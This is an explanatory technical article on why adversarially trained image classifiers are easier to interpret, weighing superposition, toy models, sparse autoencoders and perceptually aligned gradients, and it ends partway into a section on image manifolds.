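# What the interpretability of adversarially trained vision models shows about superposition

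## What are adversarial training, superposition and polysemantic neurons?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "pig" or "airliner". Adversarial training is a way of training a classifier so that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels no longer change the label. Researchers developed it for security, but from about 2018 they also noticed that people could make more sense of what the resulting networks had learned.

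Superposition is a proposed reason why ordinary networks are hard to interpret. The idea is that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap. If adversarial training reduces this overlap, that might explain why it also makes networks easier to interpret.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it even though its true class stays the same. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows a typical one. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, correctly labels a photograph of a pig but labels an altered copy that looks the same to the eye "airliner".

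The limit is written as the Greek letter epsilon (ε), and its meaning depends on which norm, or measure of size, is applied to the change. Two norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit of 4/255 lets every value move by up to 4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The size of an L2 limit can't be compared directly with that of an L∞ limit. An attacker who spread an L2 change of 3 evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image would shift each by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two of the 255 steps. An L2 limit of 3 would also let the attacker turn three black pixels white and leave the rest alone, which an L∞ limit of 4/255 forbids.

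Finding an adversarial example is an optimization problem. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it for an L∞ limit as one repeated update:

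x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y its true label, θ the model's weights and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel value, so every value moves by α. If a value is then more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to that limit.

To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images of handwritten digits and of small photographs. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do significantly better than PGD.

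Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the perturbation. At each training step PGD perturbs the current batch of images against the current weights, and the optimizer then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum lies. The theorem assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the procedure works tolerably well. The best model of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, still classified 46% of test images correctly under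 their strongest attacks. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images.

Researchers call an adversarially trained model a robust model, and one trained only on unperturbed images a standard model. "Robust" always means robust to changes of a certain size under a certain norm.

### The public ImageNet models

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, because every weight update first requires an attack. Many later studies therefore use the models that Salman and colleagues released in 2020. To test whether robust models make better starting points for other vision tasks, they trained the same architectures from scratch, with the same recipe, at nine L2 limits (ε) from 0.01 to 5 and five L∞ limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The attack during training took three PGD steps, each two-thirds of ε long. They found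 that robust models generally match or beat standard ones as starting points.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy. The table gives the percentage of unperturbed ImageNet test images that Salman and colleagues' L2 models classify correctly; ε = 0 is the standard model.

| Network | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 53.1 | 45.6 |
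| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 77.0 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 77.9 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 69.7 | 65.2 |

These models are useful for studying superposition because the number of dimensions in each layer stays fixed while ε varies. Their drawback, also visible in the table, is that they differ in accuracy as well as robustness. The ε = 5 ResNet-18 is right less than half the time, compared with 70% for the standard one. Wider networks lose less accuracy, with the widest losing 13 percentage points at ε = 5, compared with 24 for ResNet-18.

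### Features, superposition and interference

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, one per neuron. For a layer with n neurons, this list is a point in an n-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A convolutional network such as a ResNet has one such list for each position in the image.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's snout. Most work on superposition assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks on artificial data, treat a layer's activation h as a weighted sum of such directions:

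h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

Each f is a unit vector in the direction of one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active on the image. Most of the a's are usually zero, since most images lack any given feature, such as a snout. The sum is linear, but a feature may be a very complicated function of the pixels.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula implies. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively preferred "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron". Any claim that one model has fewer features than another depends on the definition used.

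Superposition is the case where k is greater than n, so that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features must overlap. It has room for vastly more directions that are almost perpendicular, a number that grows exponentially with n, and this is what makes superposition attractive. The cost shows up when one reads a feature back by projecting the activation onto its direction:

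fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fⱼ · fᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the feature's own activity. The sum is interference, the change in the feature's readout caused by other active features whose directions overlap with its own.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair overlaps by −1/2. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, the activation is zero, and no decoder can distinguish the image from one that has none of the features. Superposition is useful when features are sparse,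 meaning that each is rarely active and few are active together.

The survey adopts a definition that also requires a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Without this requirement, any set of overlapping directions would meet the definition, including directions whose values can't be recovered from the layer.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 class scores from a layer of 512 dimensions. The 1,000 class directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular. The Welch bound, a classical result, implies that at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.03 or more in absolute value. A single overlap this small would hardly matter, but interference becomes dangerous when many small terms add up with the same sign. The class directions in this layer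 are known, whereas in earlier layers researchers have to estimate the list of features.

### Polysemantic neurons

A monosemantic neuron responds to a single concept, and a polysemantic neuron to several unrelated ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these had something subtle in common, they used feature visualization, which optimizes the pixels of an image to activate a chosen neuron strongly. The resulting images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no property that all three shared. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to reverse-engineer. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

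Olah and colleagues already suspected that superposition causes polysemantic neurons. The link is firm in one direction, because a network that represents more features than it has neurons must use some neurons for several features. Researchers had noticed such neurons before *Zoom In*. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to 2016, and the general possibility to connectionist writing from 1981.

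Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes and Shi and colleagues illustrate with a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, fur and wheels. If fur has the direction (1, 0) and wheels the direction (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature, so both are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns fur into (0.71, 0.71) and wheels into (−0.71, 0.71). A picture with fur now raises both neurons, while a picture with wheels lowers the first and raises the second. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer has two dimensions for its two features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and projecting the activation onto the fur direction returns the strength of fur exactly.

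Elhage and colleagues observe that an activation function such as a ReLU makes the neuron axes special, which encourages features to line up with them but does not guarantee that they will. After a ReLU no activation is negative, which rules out the rotated wheel direction above. But two features with the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) would pass through a ReLU unchanged and still share both neurons. Subtracting half of the second neuron's activation from the first leaves only the first feature, so again two dimensions are enough for two features. Polysemantic neurons also appear in small networks with capacity to spare. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network.

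### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions but not necessarily neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used SAEs on language models to try to undo superposition, and researchers have since applied them to vision models.

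Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the two usual designs. In both, the network under study stays frozen while the SAE learns from its activations. An encoder takes an activation x and computes a code z, with many more entries than x has dimensions:

z = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc )

A decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, weighted by the corresponding entry of z. This has the same form as the weighted sum of features above, so researchers treat the columns as estimates of the feature directions.

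Training minimizes the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its copy. This loss alone would not produce a sparse code, but there are two common ways to enforce one. The L1 method adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of z, so every active entry increases the loss. The penalty also shrinks the active entries. In the simplest case, with a single dictionary direction of length 1 and a true activity of a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. The SAE therefore underestimates the feature even when it has found the right direction. TopK, the method that Gao and colleagues prefer, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. This removes the shrinkage and lets the researcher fix the number of active entries exactly. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes the same scheme for vision models, with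 a ReLU before the TopK step.

A practical weakness of SAEs is that dictionary entries can die, meaning they stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of entries die when they took no countermeasures. They also warn against treating low reconstruction loss as the goal, because an infinitely large dictionary could give each activation its own entry and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry at a time, without revealing any structure.

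### From readable models to less superposition

Elhage and colleagues connected adversarial robustness to superposition in 2022. They reasoned that if attacks exploit interference, then making a model robust would mean giving up some superposition, and robust models "might be more interpretable". They offered this as something one could argue and were hesitant to say how far it holds in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) list the interpretability of robust models among six known phenomena that superposition could explain. They argue that without superposition, neurons can be monosemantic and less noisy.

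Less superposition could explain why robust models are easier to read, but so could other changes. As in the rotation example, training might only turn the feature directions towards the neuron axes, which would make neurons monosemantic without removing any features. Another possible explanation, which Salman and colleagues take from earlier work, is that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to signals that people also ignore. The network would then have different features, closer to the ones people use, but not necessarily fewer of them.

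"Easier to read" also covers several observations. Robust models have input gradients that look like the object in the picture, their feature visualizations are cleaner, and some studies report neurons that people can name more easily. Superposition bears most directly on the neurons. Connecting overlapping directions inside a layer to how gradients look in pixels takes a longer argument.

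## What does less superposition predict about a robust model?

Superposition could explain why robust models are easier to interpret. If attackers exploit interference between features that share dimensions, adversarial training pushes a model to share dimensions less, which leaves each neuron with fewer meanings.

Elhage and colleagues called the strongest form of this argument a "superposition maximalist stance" and noted that some compelling theories of adversarial examples don't involve superposition. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis went further and took seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples.

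### How overlap helps an attacker

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues takes a list x of feature strengths, compresses it into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and then tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, so the entry of WᵀW in row j and column i is the overlap fⱼ · fᵢ. If feature 1 has length 1 and overlaps with no other feature, its row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and its readout depends only on feature 1. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, …).

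Suppose an attacker may change x by some δ with an L2 length of at most ε. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature j changes by the dot product of its row with δ. This is largest when δ is proportional to the row, and it then equals ε times the row's length. The length of the row is therefore the worst-case gain of the readout:

gain = √(1 + Σ (fⱼ · fᵢ)²), summed over all i other than j

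A feature that overlaps each of 100 others by 0.1 has a gain of √(1 + 100 × 0.01) = 1.41, compared with 1 for a feature with no overlap.

The 41% increase understates how much overlap helps an attacker. Without overlap, an attacker can raise the readout for "dog's snout" only by adding some snout. If 100 other features each overlap with the snout feature by 0.1, the attacker can leave the snout alone and raise each of them by 0.1. This change has an L2 length of 1 and raises the readout by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real snout at full strength would. An L∞ limit on the feature strengths helps the attacker even more, because every entry can then move by the full ε. The gain is then the sum of the absolute overlaps, 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11.

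Natural inputs rarely do anything like this. If each of the 100 features is active on 1% of images, an average image has one of them active, which shifts the snout readout by about 0.1. A small negative bias followed by a ReLU removes errors of that size. Gorton and Lewis point out that this filter works only while the total interference stays small, and that an attacker can coordinate many small activations to push the total past what the filter removes. The attacker can also do this at each layer, since false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. They suggest, as an intuition rather than a formal derivation, that standard training minimizes average interference while adversarial training minimizes worst-case interference.

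The number of features per dimension sets a lower bound on the typical gain. For k directions of length 1 in n dimensions, with k greater than n, Shi and colleagues show that the sum of all squared overlaps, counting each pair twice, is at least k(k − n)/n. Dividing by k and adding 1 shows that the mean squared gain is at least k/n. The typical (root-mean-square) gain is therefore at least 1.41 with two features per dimension and at least 2.24 with five. A model that has reached this bound can't lower its typical gain by rearranging its features, so it has to represent fewer of them. This is why Elhage and colleagues expected robust models to perform worse.

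### Adversarial training in toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's L2 norm. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers briefly tried adversarial training, and it reduced superposition. But to eliminate it they needed attacks of 80% of the input norm, which they found unsatisfying.

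Gorton and Lewis studied the question more thoroughly in models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data that ranged from dense to sparse, then trained a second set on the same kinds of data with half of the loss coming from attacked inputs. They measured features per dimension as the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of hidden dimensions, following Elhage and colleagues. This works because a feature's direction in a toy model has a length of about 1 if the model represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't.

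At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis also compared the feature overlaps in one standard and one robust model, and found about twice as much mean interference in the standard model. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the standard model but only a few in the robust one. Since only the training procedure differed within each pair, this is good causal evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition, at least in this toy model. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the effect and traced it to robust models representing fewer features.

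Gorton and Lewis's robust models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Vulnerability also dipped when features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along one axis. Each member of such a pair has an overlap of −1 with its partner, so its gain is 1.41, the same as in the example with 100 small overlaps. But when one member is active, it pushes the other's readout below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. If so, a network might gain some robustness by rearranging its features without dropping any.

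### What happens when every class has its own dimension

Stevinson and colleagues moved from rebuilding features to classification. In their synthetic task the input is a list of numbers in groups, one group per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The researchers can therefore recompute the true class after any perturbation and count only genuine adversarial examples. A linear network compresses the input with an encoder matrix E and then computes each class score by projecting onto that class's direction w. They prove that the best L2 attack for raising class t relative to class s is proportional to

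Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

The attacks that PGD found matched this formula closely, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Attacks did succeed when there were more classes than dimensions. In networks with two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% at one class per dimension to 75.8% at two, 31.0% at three and 11.1% at four. Accuracy can be below 100% even when no attack succeeds, because it also counts inputs that the network misclassified before the attack. As Shi and colleagues observe, this test changed the ratio of classes to dimensions. Adversarial training changes neither number, so a robust image model with more features than dimensions could make its feature directions perpendicular only by dropping features.

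The formula may also explain why attacks on standard models look like noise. If class directions overlap, the best attack changes inputs that belong to classes other than s and t. Stevinson and colleagues saw something similar in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the ten class scores. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well when the narrow layer had two dimensions (correlation 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16).

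However, giving these image models ten dimensions for their ten classes did not make them robust. Their accuracy under attack was 13.8%, compared with 11.5% for the models with two dimensions, even though accuracy on clean images rose from 58% to 89%. The cause might be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, or it might be something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

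The "not necessary" part is a problem for the explanation of why robust models are readable. If standard image classifiers are vulnerable for other reasons, adversarial training could fix those and leave superposition unchanged. For example, an attacker has to change pixels, and in the linear case the gain from pixels to the difference between two class scores is the length of Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ). Training can shorten this vector by making the encoder E respond less to small pixel patterns, without changing the overlap between any two class directions.

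### Predictions for image classifiers

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, state the core prediction: if superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers have to test consequences of the idea. Compared with a standard model of the same architecture, a robust model should have:

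- Fewer features per dimension. This is closest to the definition of superposition, but it requires some way of counting features.
- More orthogonal feature directions. Dropping features makes this possible, because it lowers the minimum total overlap. A better arrangement of the same features could also produce it.
- Activations that a sparse dictionary rebuilds better. With the same number of active entries, an SAE should make smaller errors. Gorton and Lewis reason that with less superposition the SAE has fewer features to learn, fewer of them are active on any one image, and it is less likely to mistake one for another. They report smaller errors in robust ResNet-18 models.
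- Fewer concepts per neuron. This prediction matters most to someone trying to read the network, and it is also the furthest removed from the arithmetic of interference.

Each effect should also grow with ε, which researchers can check on the ImageNet models of Salman and colleagues. Superposition would be a less convincing explanation if a measure changed sharply between the standard model and the robust model trained with the smallest ε, then stayed flat as ε increased.

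The explanation also predicts that wider networks lose less accuracy, as Salman and colleagues found. But this is weak evidence for it, since any theory in which robustness requires extra capacity predicts the same thing.

### Orthogonal features need not line up with neurons

As the example of fur and wheels showed, features can be perpendicular without lining up with neurons, and interference doesn't depend on whether they line up. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer of their basic toy model, by replacing W with OW for some rotation O, doesn't change the model's behaviour, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. All overlaps, gains and attacks stay the same, so nothing in this model would make adversarial training favour neurons with one meaning over neurons with several. Stevinson and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their linear classifiers, where two networks that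 differ only by such a rotation have identical best attacks.

Any pressure for features to align with neurons has to come from somewhere else, most plausibly the activation function. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models with ten features, five hidden neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. When features were often active, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer and the models packed in more of them, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were. In these models, less superposition went with more monosemantic neurons. The researchers showed only the best of 1,000 training runs for each level of sparsity, but they say typical runs often gave similar solutions.

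Real networks might not align so well, for several reasons. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, suggests that training often ends in a good but imperfect solution that happens to mix unrelated features. If the features are rare, mixing them does little harm, because it causes errors mainly when both are present. Two features that tend to occur together may also share a neuron. Mixing also helps with some computations. For example, a network can calculate the product of x and y from the squares of x + y and x − y, using neurons that respond to both x and y even though the problem has only two dimensions. Bereska and colleagues add that noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, can lead a network to spread each feature over several neurons.

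Chan had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers see. So the gap between polysemanticity and superposition may be small in practice.

Aligning features with neurons is also not enough by itself to make the neurons monosemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that a single neuron can represent several features that no other neuron represents. Each of those features lies exactly along the neuron's axis, but the neuron is still polysemantic.

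### A neuron with one meaning can still be unfamiliar

A robust model with perpendicular features and one neuron for each could still be hard to read if people didn't recognize the features. Elhage and colleagues deliberately allow for such features. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on an important chemical structure that scientists had not yet discovered, that structure would still be a feature. An image classifier might similarly rely on a statistical property of textures that nobody has a word for.

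In the toy models, whether a feature survives depends on how much it helps the model and how much interference it causes, not on whether a person would recognize it. Defining features as properties that people understand, an option that Elhage and colleagues considered, doesn't easily close this gap between what the model represents and what people recognize. Under that definition, fewer features would mean fewer recognizable concepts, and patterns that people can't name would not be counted even if they were still in the network.

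The gap also makes the prediction about neurons harder to test. A person who looks at the images that most activate a neuron may see nothing the images have in common and call the neuron polysemantic, even though it responds to one property that the person can't see.

The superposition explanation also needs a reason why the features that survive adversarial training should be familiar to people. The obvious reason is the rival explanation, that adversarial training makes a network ignore the signals that people ignore. That may well be right, but it would make a network easier to interpret even if every layer had more than enough dimensions to represent its features without superposition.

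## Why do the gradients of robust classifiers resemble the objects they recognize?

An input gradient is the gradient of the loss or a class score with respect to the pixels. It has one number for each pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture. The picture usually looks like static for a standard model, even if the model classifies the image correctly, but for a robust model it often looks like a rough sketch of the object.

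Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reported this difference on handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified ImageNet with broad classes such as dog and bird. They left the gradients unprocessed apart from rescaling them and clipping extreme values. The robust models' gradients followed edges and other features a person would look at, while the standard models' gradients had no coherent pattern. The evidence consisted of pictures, and they called their experiments exploratory.

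They also followed the gradient for many steps. On the simplified ImageNet, they allowed an L2 change of 40, compared with 1 during training. Attacking a robust model this way turned a picture into something that looked like another class, while attacking a standard model produced a noisy copy of the original.

### Measuring the resemblance

Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned, but they use the term for different things, as Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Some mean that a single gradient highlights the relevant parts of an image, and others mean that following the gradient over many steps produces a recognizable image. A model can have the second property without the first, because many small steps can average out noise that would dominate any single gradient.

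Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed an early measure for single gradients. If x is the image and g is the gradient of the score of the predicted class, the alignment is

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

Alignment is the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. It is easy to compute, but it depends on how the pixels are encoded. For example, subtracting the mean brightness changes the result. A gradient that copied the background instead of the object would also score well.

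Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with the score, which they calculated from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The score is the direction in which to change the pixels to make the image more probable. They used it as a substitute for the gradients of the best possible classifier, which nobody has access to. To measure how similar the gradient and the score look, they used LPIPS, a metric that compares the activations two images produce in an older classifier and that agrees well with human judgements.

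By this measure, the gradients of Salman and colleagues' public ImageNet models become more aligned as ε increases. Srinivas and colleagues also trained much more robust models on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. In those experiments, however, alignment peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then fell, along with accuracy.

### Other routes to robustness

Adversarial training might produce these gradients through some quirk of its own. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

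f̂(x) = average of f(x + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

A small change to x barely alters the set of noisy copies, so it barely alters the average. This gives a mathematical guarantee that the label stays the same within a certain L2 distance of x, which adversarial training does not provide.

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise and no adversarial examples. When they followed its gradient toward a target class, up to an L2 distance of 40, the images came to resemble that class much as they did with an adversarially trained network. With a noise level of σ = 1, this tended to produce one coherent object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object around the image. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network, which is known to give much better guaranteed accuracy, made little visible difference to the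 quality of the images. All these comparisons were made by eye, on images produced over many gradient steps.

Later measurements support the same conclusion for single gradients. Etmann and colleagues made networks robust by penalizing the length of the loss gradient. Srinivas and colleagues found aligned gradients with that penalty, with smoothing and with adversarial training. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives some theoretical support for the noise-based approach by deriving a gradient-alignment objective from training with Gaussian noise.

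Smoothing also complicates the superposition explanation. An older technique called SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of one image, which gives sharper pictures even for a standard network. It leaves the network's weights and feature directions unchanged, so some of the static in a standard gradient can disappear without any change in superposition.

### A linear classifier with a cleaner gradient

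Tsipras and colleagues use an example that can be worked out by hand to explain how robust training changes what a classifier relies on. The label y is +1 or −1. The input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With 100 weak features and η = 0.2, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 58% of the time. But the average of all 100 has a mean of 0.2y and a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

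If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.4 (an L∞ limit), shifting each weak feature by 0.4 against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.2y to −0.2y. The average is then right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature is still right 95% of the time, since a change of 0.4 can't turn +1 into a negative number.

Standard training uses everything. The best classifier for unperturbed inputs adds up the evidence from all 101 features and is right 99.2% of the time. Its score is

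2.94 × (strong feature) + 0.4 × (sum of the weak features)

where 2.94 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05 and 0.4 is twice η. The gradient of a linear score is simply its list of weights, so this gradient has one entry of 2.94 and a hundred entries of 0.4. The weak features account for about 65% of its squared length.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training instead sets the weights of all the weak features to zero. The worst L∞ attack on a linear classifier lowers the margin in favour of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A weak feature with weight w adds 0.2w to the margin on average, but the attack subtracts 0.4w, so any weight on it does harm. The strong feature adds 0.9w on average, and the attack again subtracts 0.4w, so it still helps. The trained classifier is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, and its gradient contains only the strong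 feature.

They found much the same with real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, using the 784 pixels as features. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that had almost no correlation with the label. The robust one used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by ε. On the training images, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 98% to 94% but raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 76%. Ordinary training on just the most strongly correlated pixels made a classifier more robust than adversarial training did.

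A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It has no hidden layer in which to store features in superposition, yet robust training still makes its gradients cleaner. Cleaner gradients in a deep network are therefore weak evidence that robust training has reduced superposition there.

If superposition requires that a decoder can recover each feature, the score is not an example of it, even though the score can be viewed as a one-dimensional layer in which 101 features overlap completely. The classifier combines the features into an answer instead of storing them, and no decoder can recover 101 separate values from a single sum.

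A better objection is that deep networks are not linear, and their gradients may look like static for other reasons. The classifier above has the same gradient for every input, whereas a deep network's gradient varies from image to image. Several explanations for why robust training makes those gradients less noisy don't involve superposition either.

### Farther and smoother decision boundaries

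A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. Etmann and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier at an image as the L2 distance to the nearest boundary. For a linear classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of x · w, this distance is

|x · w| / ‖w‖

The gradient of the score is w, so the distance to the boundary equals the alignment α(x). Suppose an image has a length of 100 and its cosine with the gradient is 0.01. The boundary is then at a distance of 1. Moving it to a distance of 5 requires raising the cosine to 0.05, which makes the gradient look more like the image.

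A constant term in the score weakens the link, because it can move the boundary without changing the gradient's direction. Deep networks have many such terms, and their gradients also vary from input to input. Etmann and colleagues therefore tested the link on networks for handwritten digits and on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, using gradient penalties of different strengths. As a model's median distance to the boundary increased, its median alignment rose on ImageNet, while on digits it rose and then levelled off.

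Within a single ImageNet model, however, images farther from the boundary were no more aligned with their gradients than images close to it. Bad distance estimates are unlikely to be the reason, because two ways of estimating the distance agreed well. Etmann and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the networks more linear overall, and so more like the simple case. Their theory therefore explains why robust models differ from standard ones on average better than it explains why a particular gradient looks the way it does.

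Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, 2021) focus on how quickly the gradient changes. A network with ReLU activations divides the space of images into small regions and computes a linear function within each. The gradient at an image is perpendicular to the decision boundary the network would have if that region's linear function applied everywhere. In a standard network, the linear function often changes between the image and the actual boundary, so the gradient can be perpendicular to a boundary that doesn't exist.

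They show that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance and the nearest boundary is r away, then the gradient at the image differs from the gradient at the boundary by at most λr. Robust models have a smaller λ because their boundaries are smoother, but they also have a larger r, so the bound gets tighter only if λ falls faster than r grows.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference directly on ResNet-50 models for ImageNet. The difference was 8.48 for the standard model, 2.25 and 1.61 for models trained with L∞ limits of 4/255 and 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained with an L2 limit of 3. These numbers exaggerate the change in direction. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so 8.48 must partly reflect the gradients' length, which robust training reduces.

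Their more interesting test leaves the network alone and changes how they compute the picture. They find the nearest adversarial example, average the gradients along the straight line from there to the image, and multiply the result by the difference between the two. To judge the pictures, they calculated what share of the total attribution fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object:

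| Method | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 (L2, ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 47% | 60% |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary | 47% | 60% |
| Average over noisy copies | 55% | 62% |
| Average along the line from the boundary | 54% | 74% |

Robust training raised the share for the plain gradient by 13 percentage points. Averaging gradients in the standard network, with its weights unchanged, gave more than half that gain. But the gradient at the nearest boundary did no better than the gradient at the image, so the direction of that boundary can't explain the clean pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good picture has to combine several boundaries. Averaging over noisy copies worked about as well in the standard network, though, so the simplest explanation is that its gradients change erratically over short distances and any sensible local average helps.

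### Directions in which images do not vary

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Researchers often picture them as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Some small changes to an image stay on this surface and produce another plausible image, but most leave it and add faint noise.

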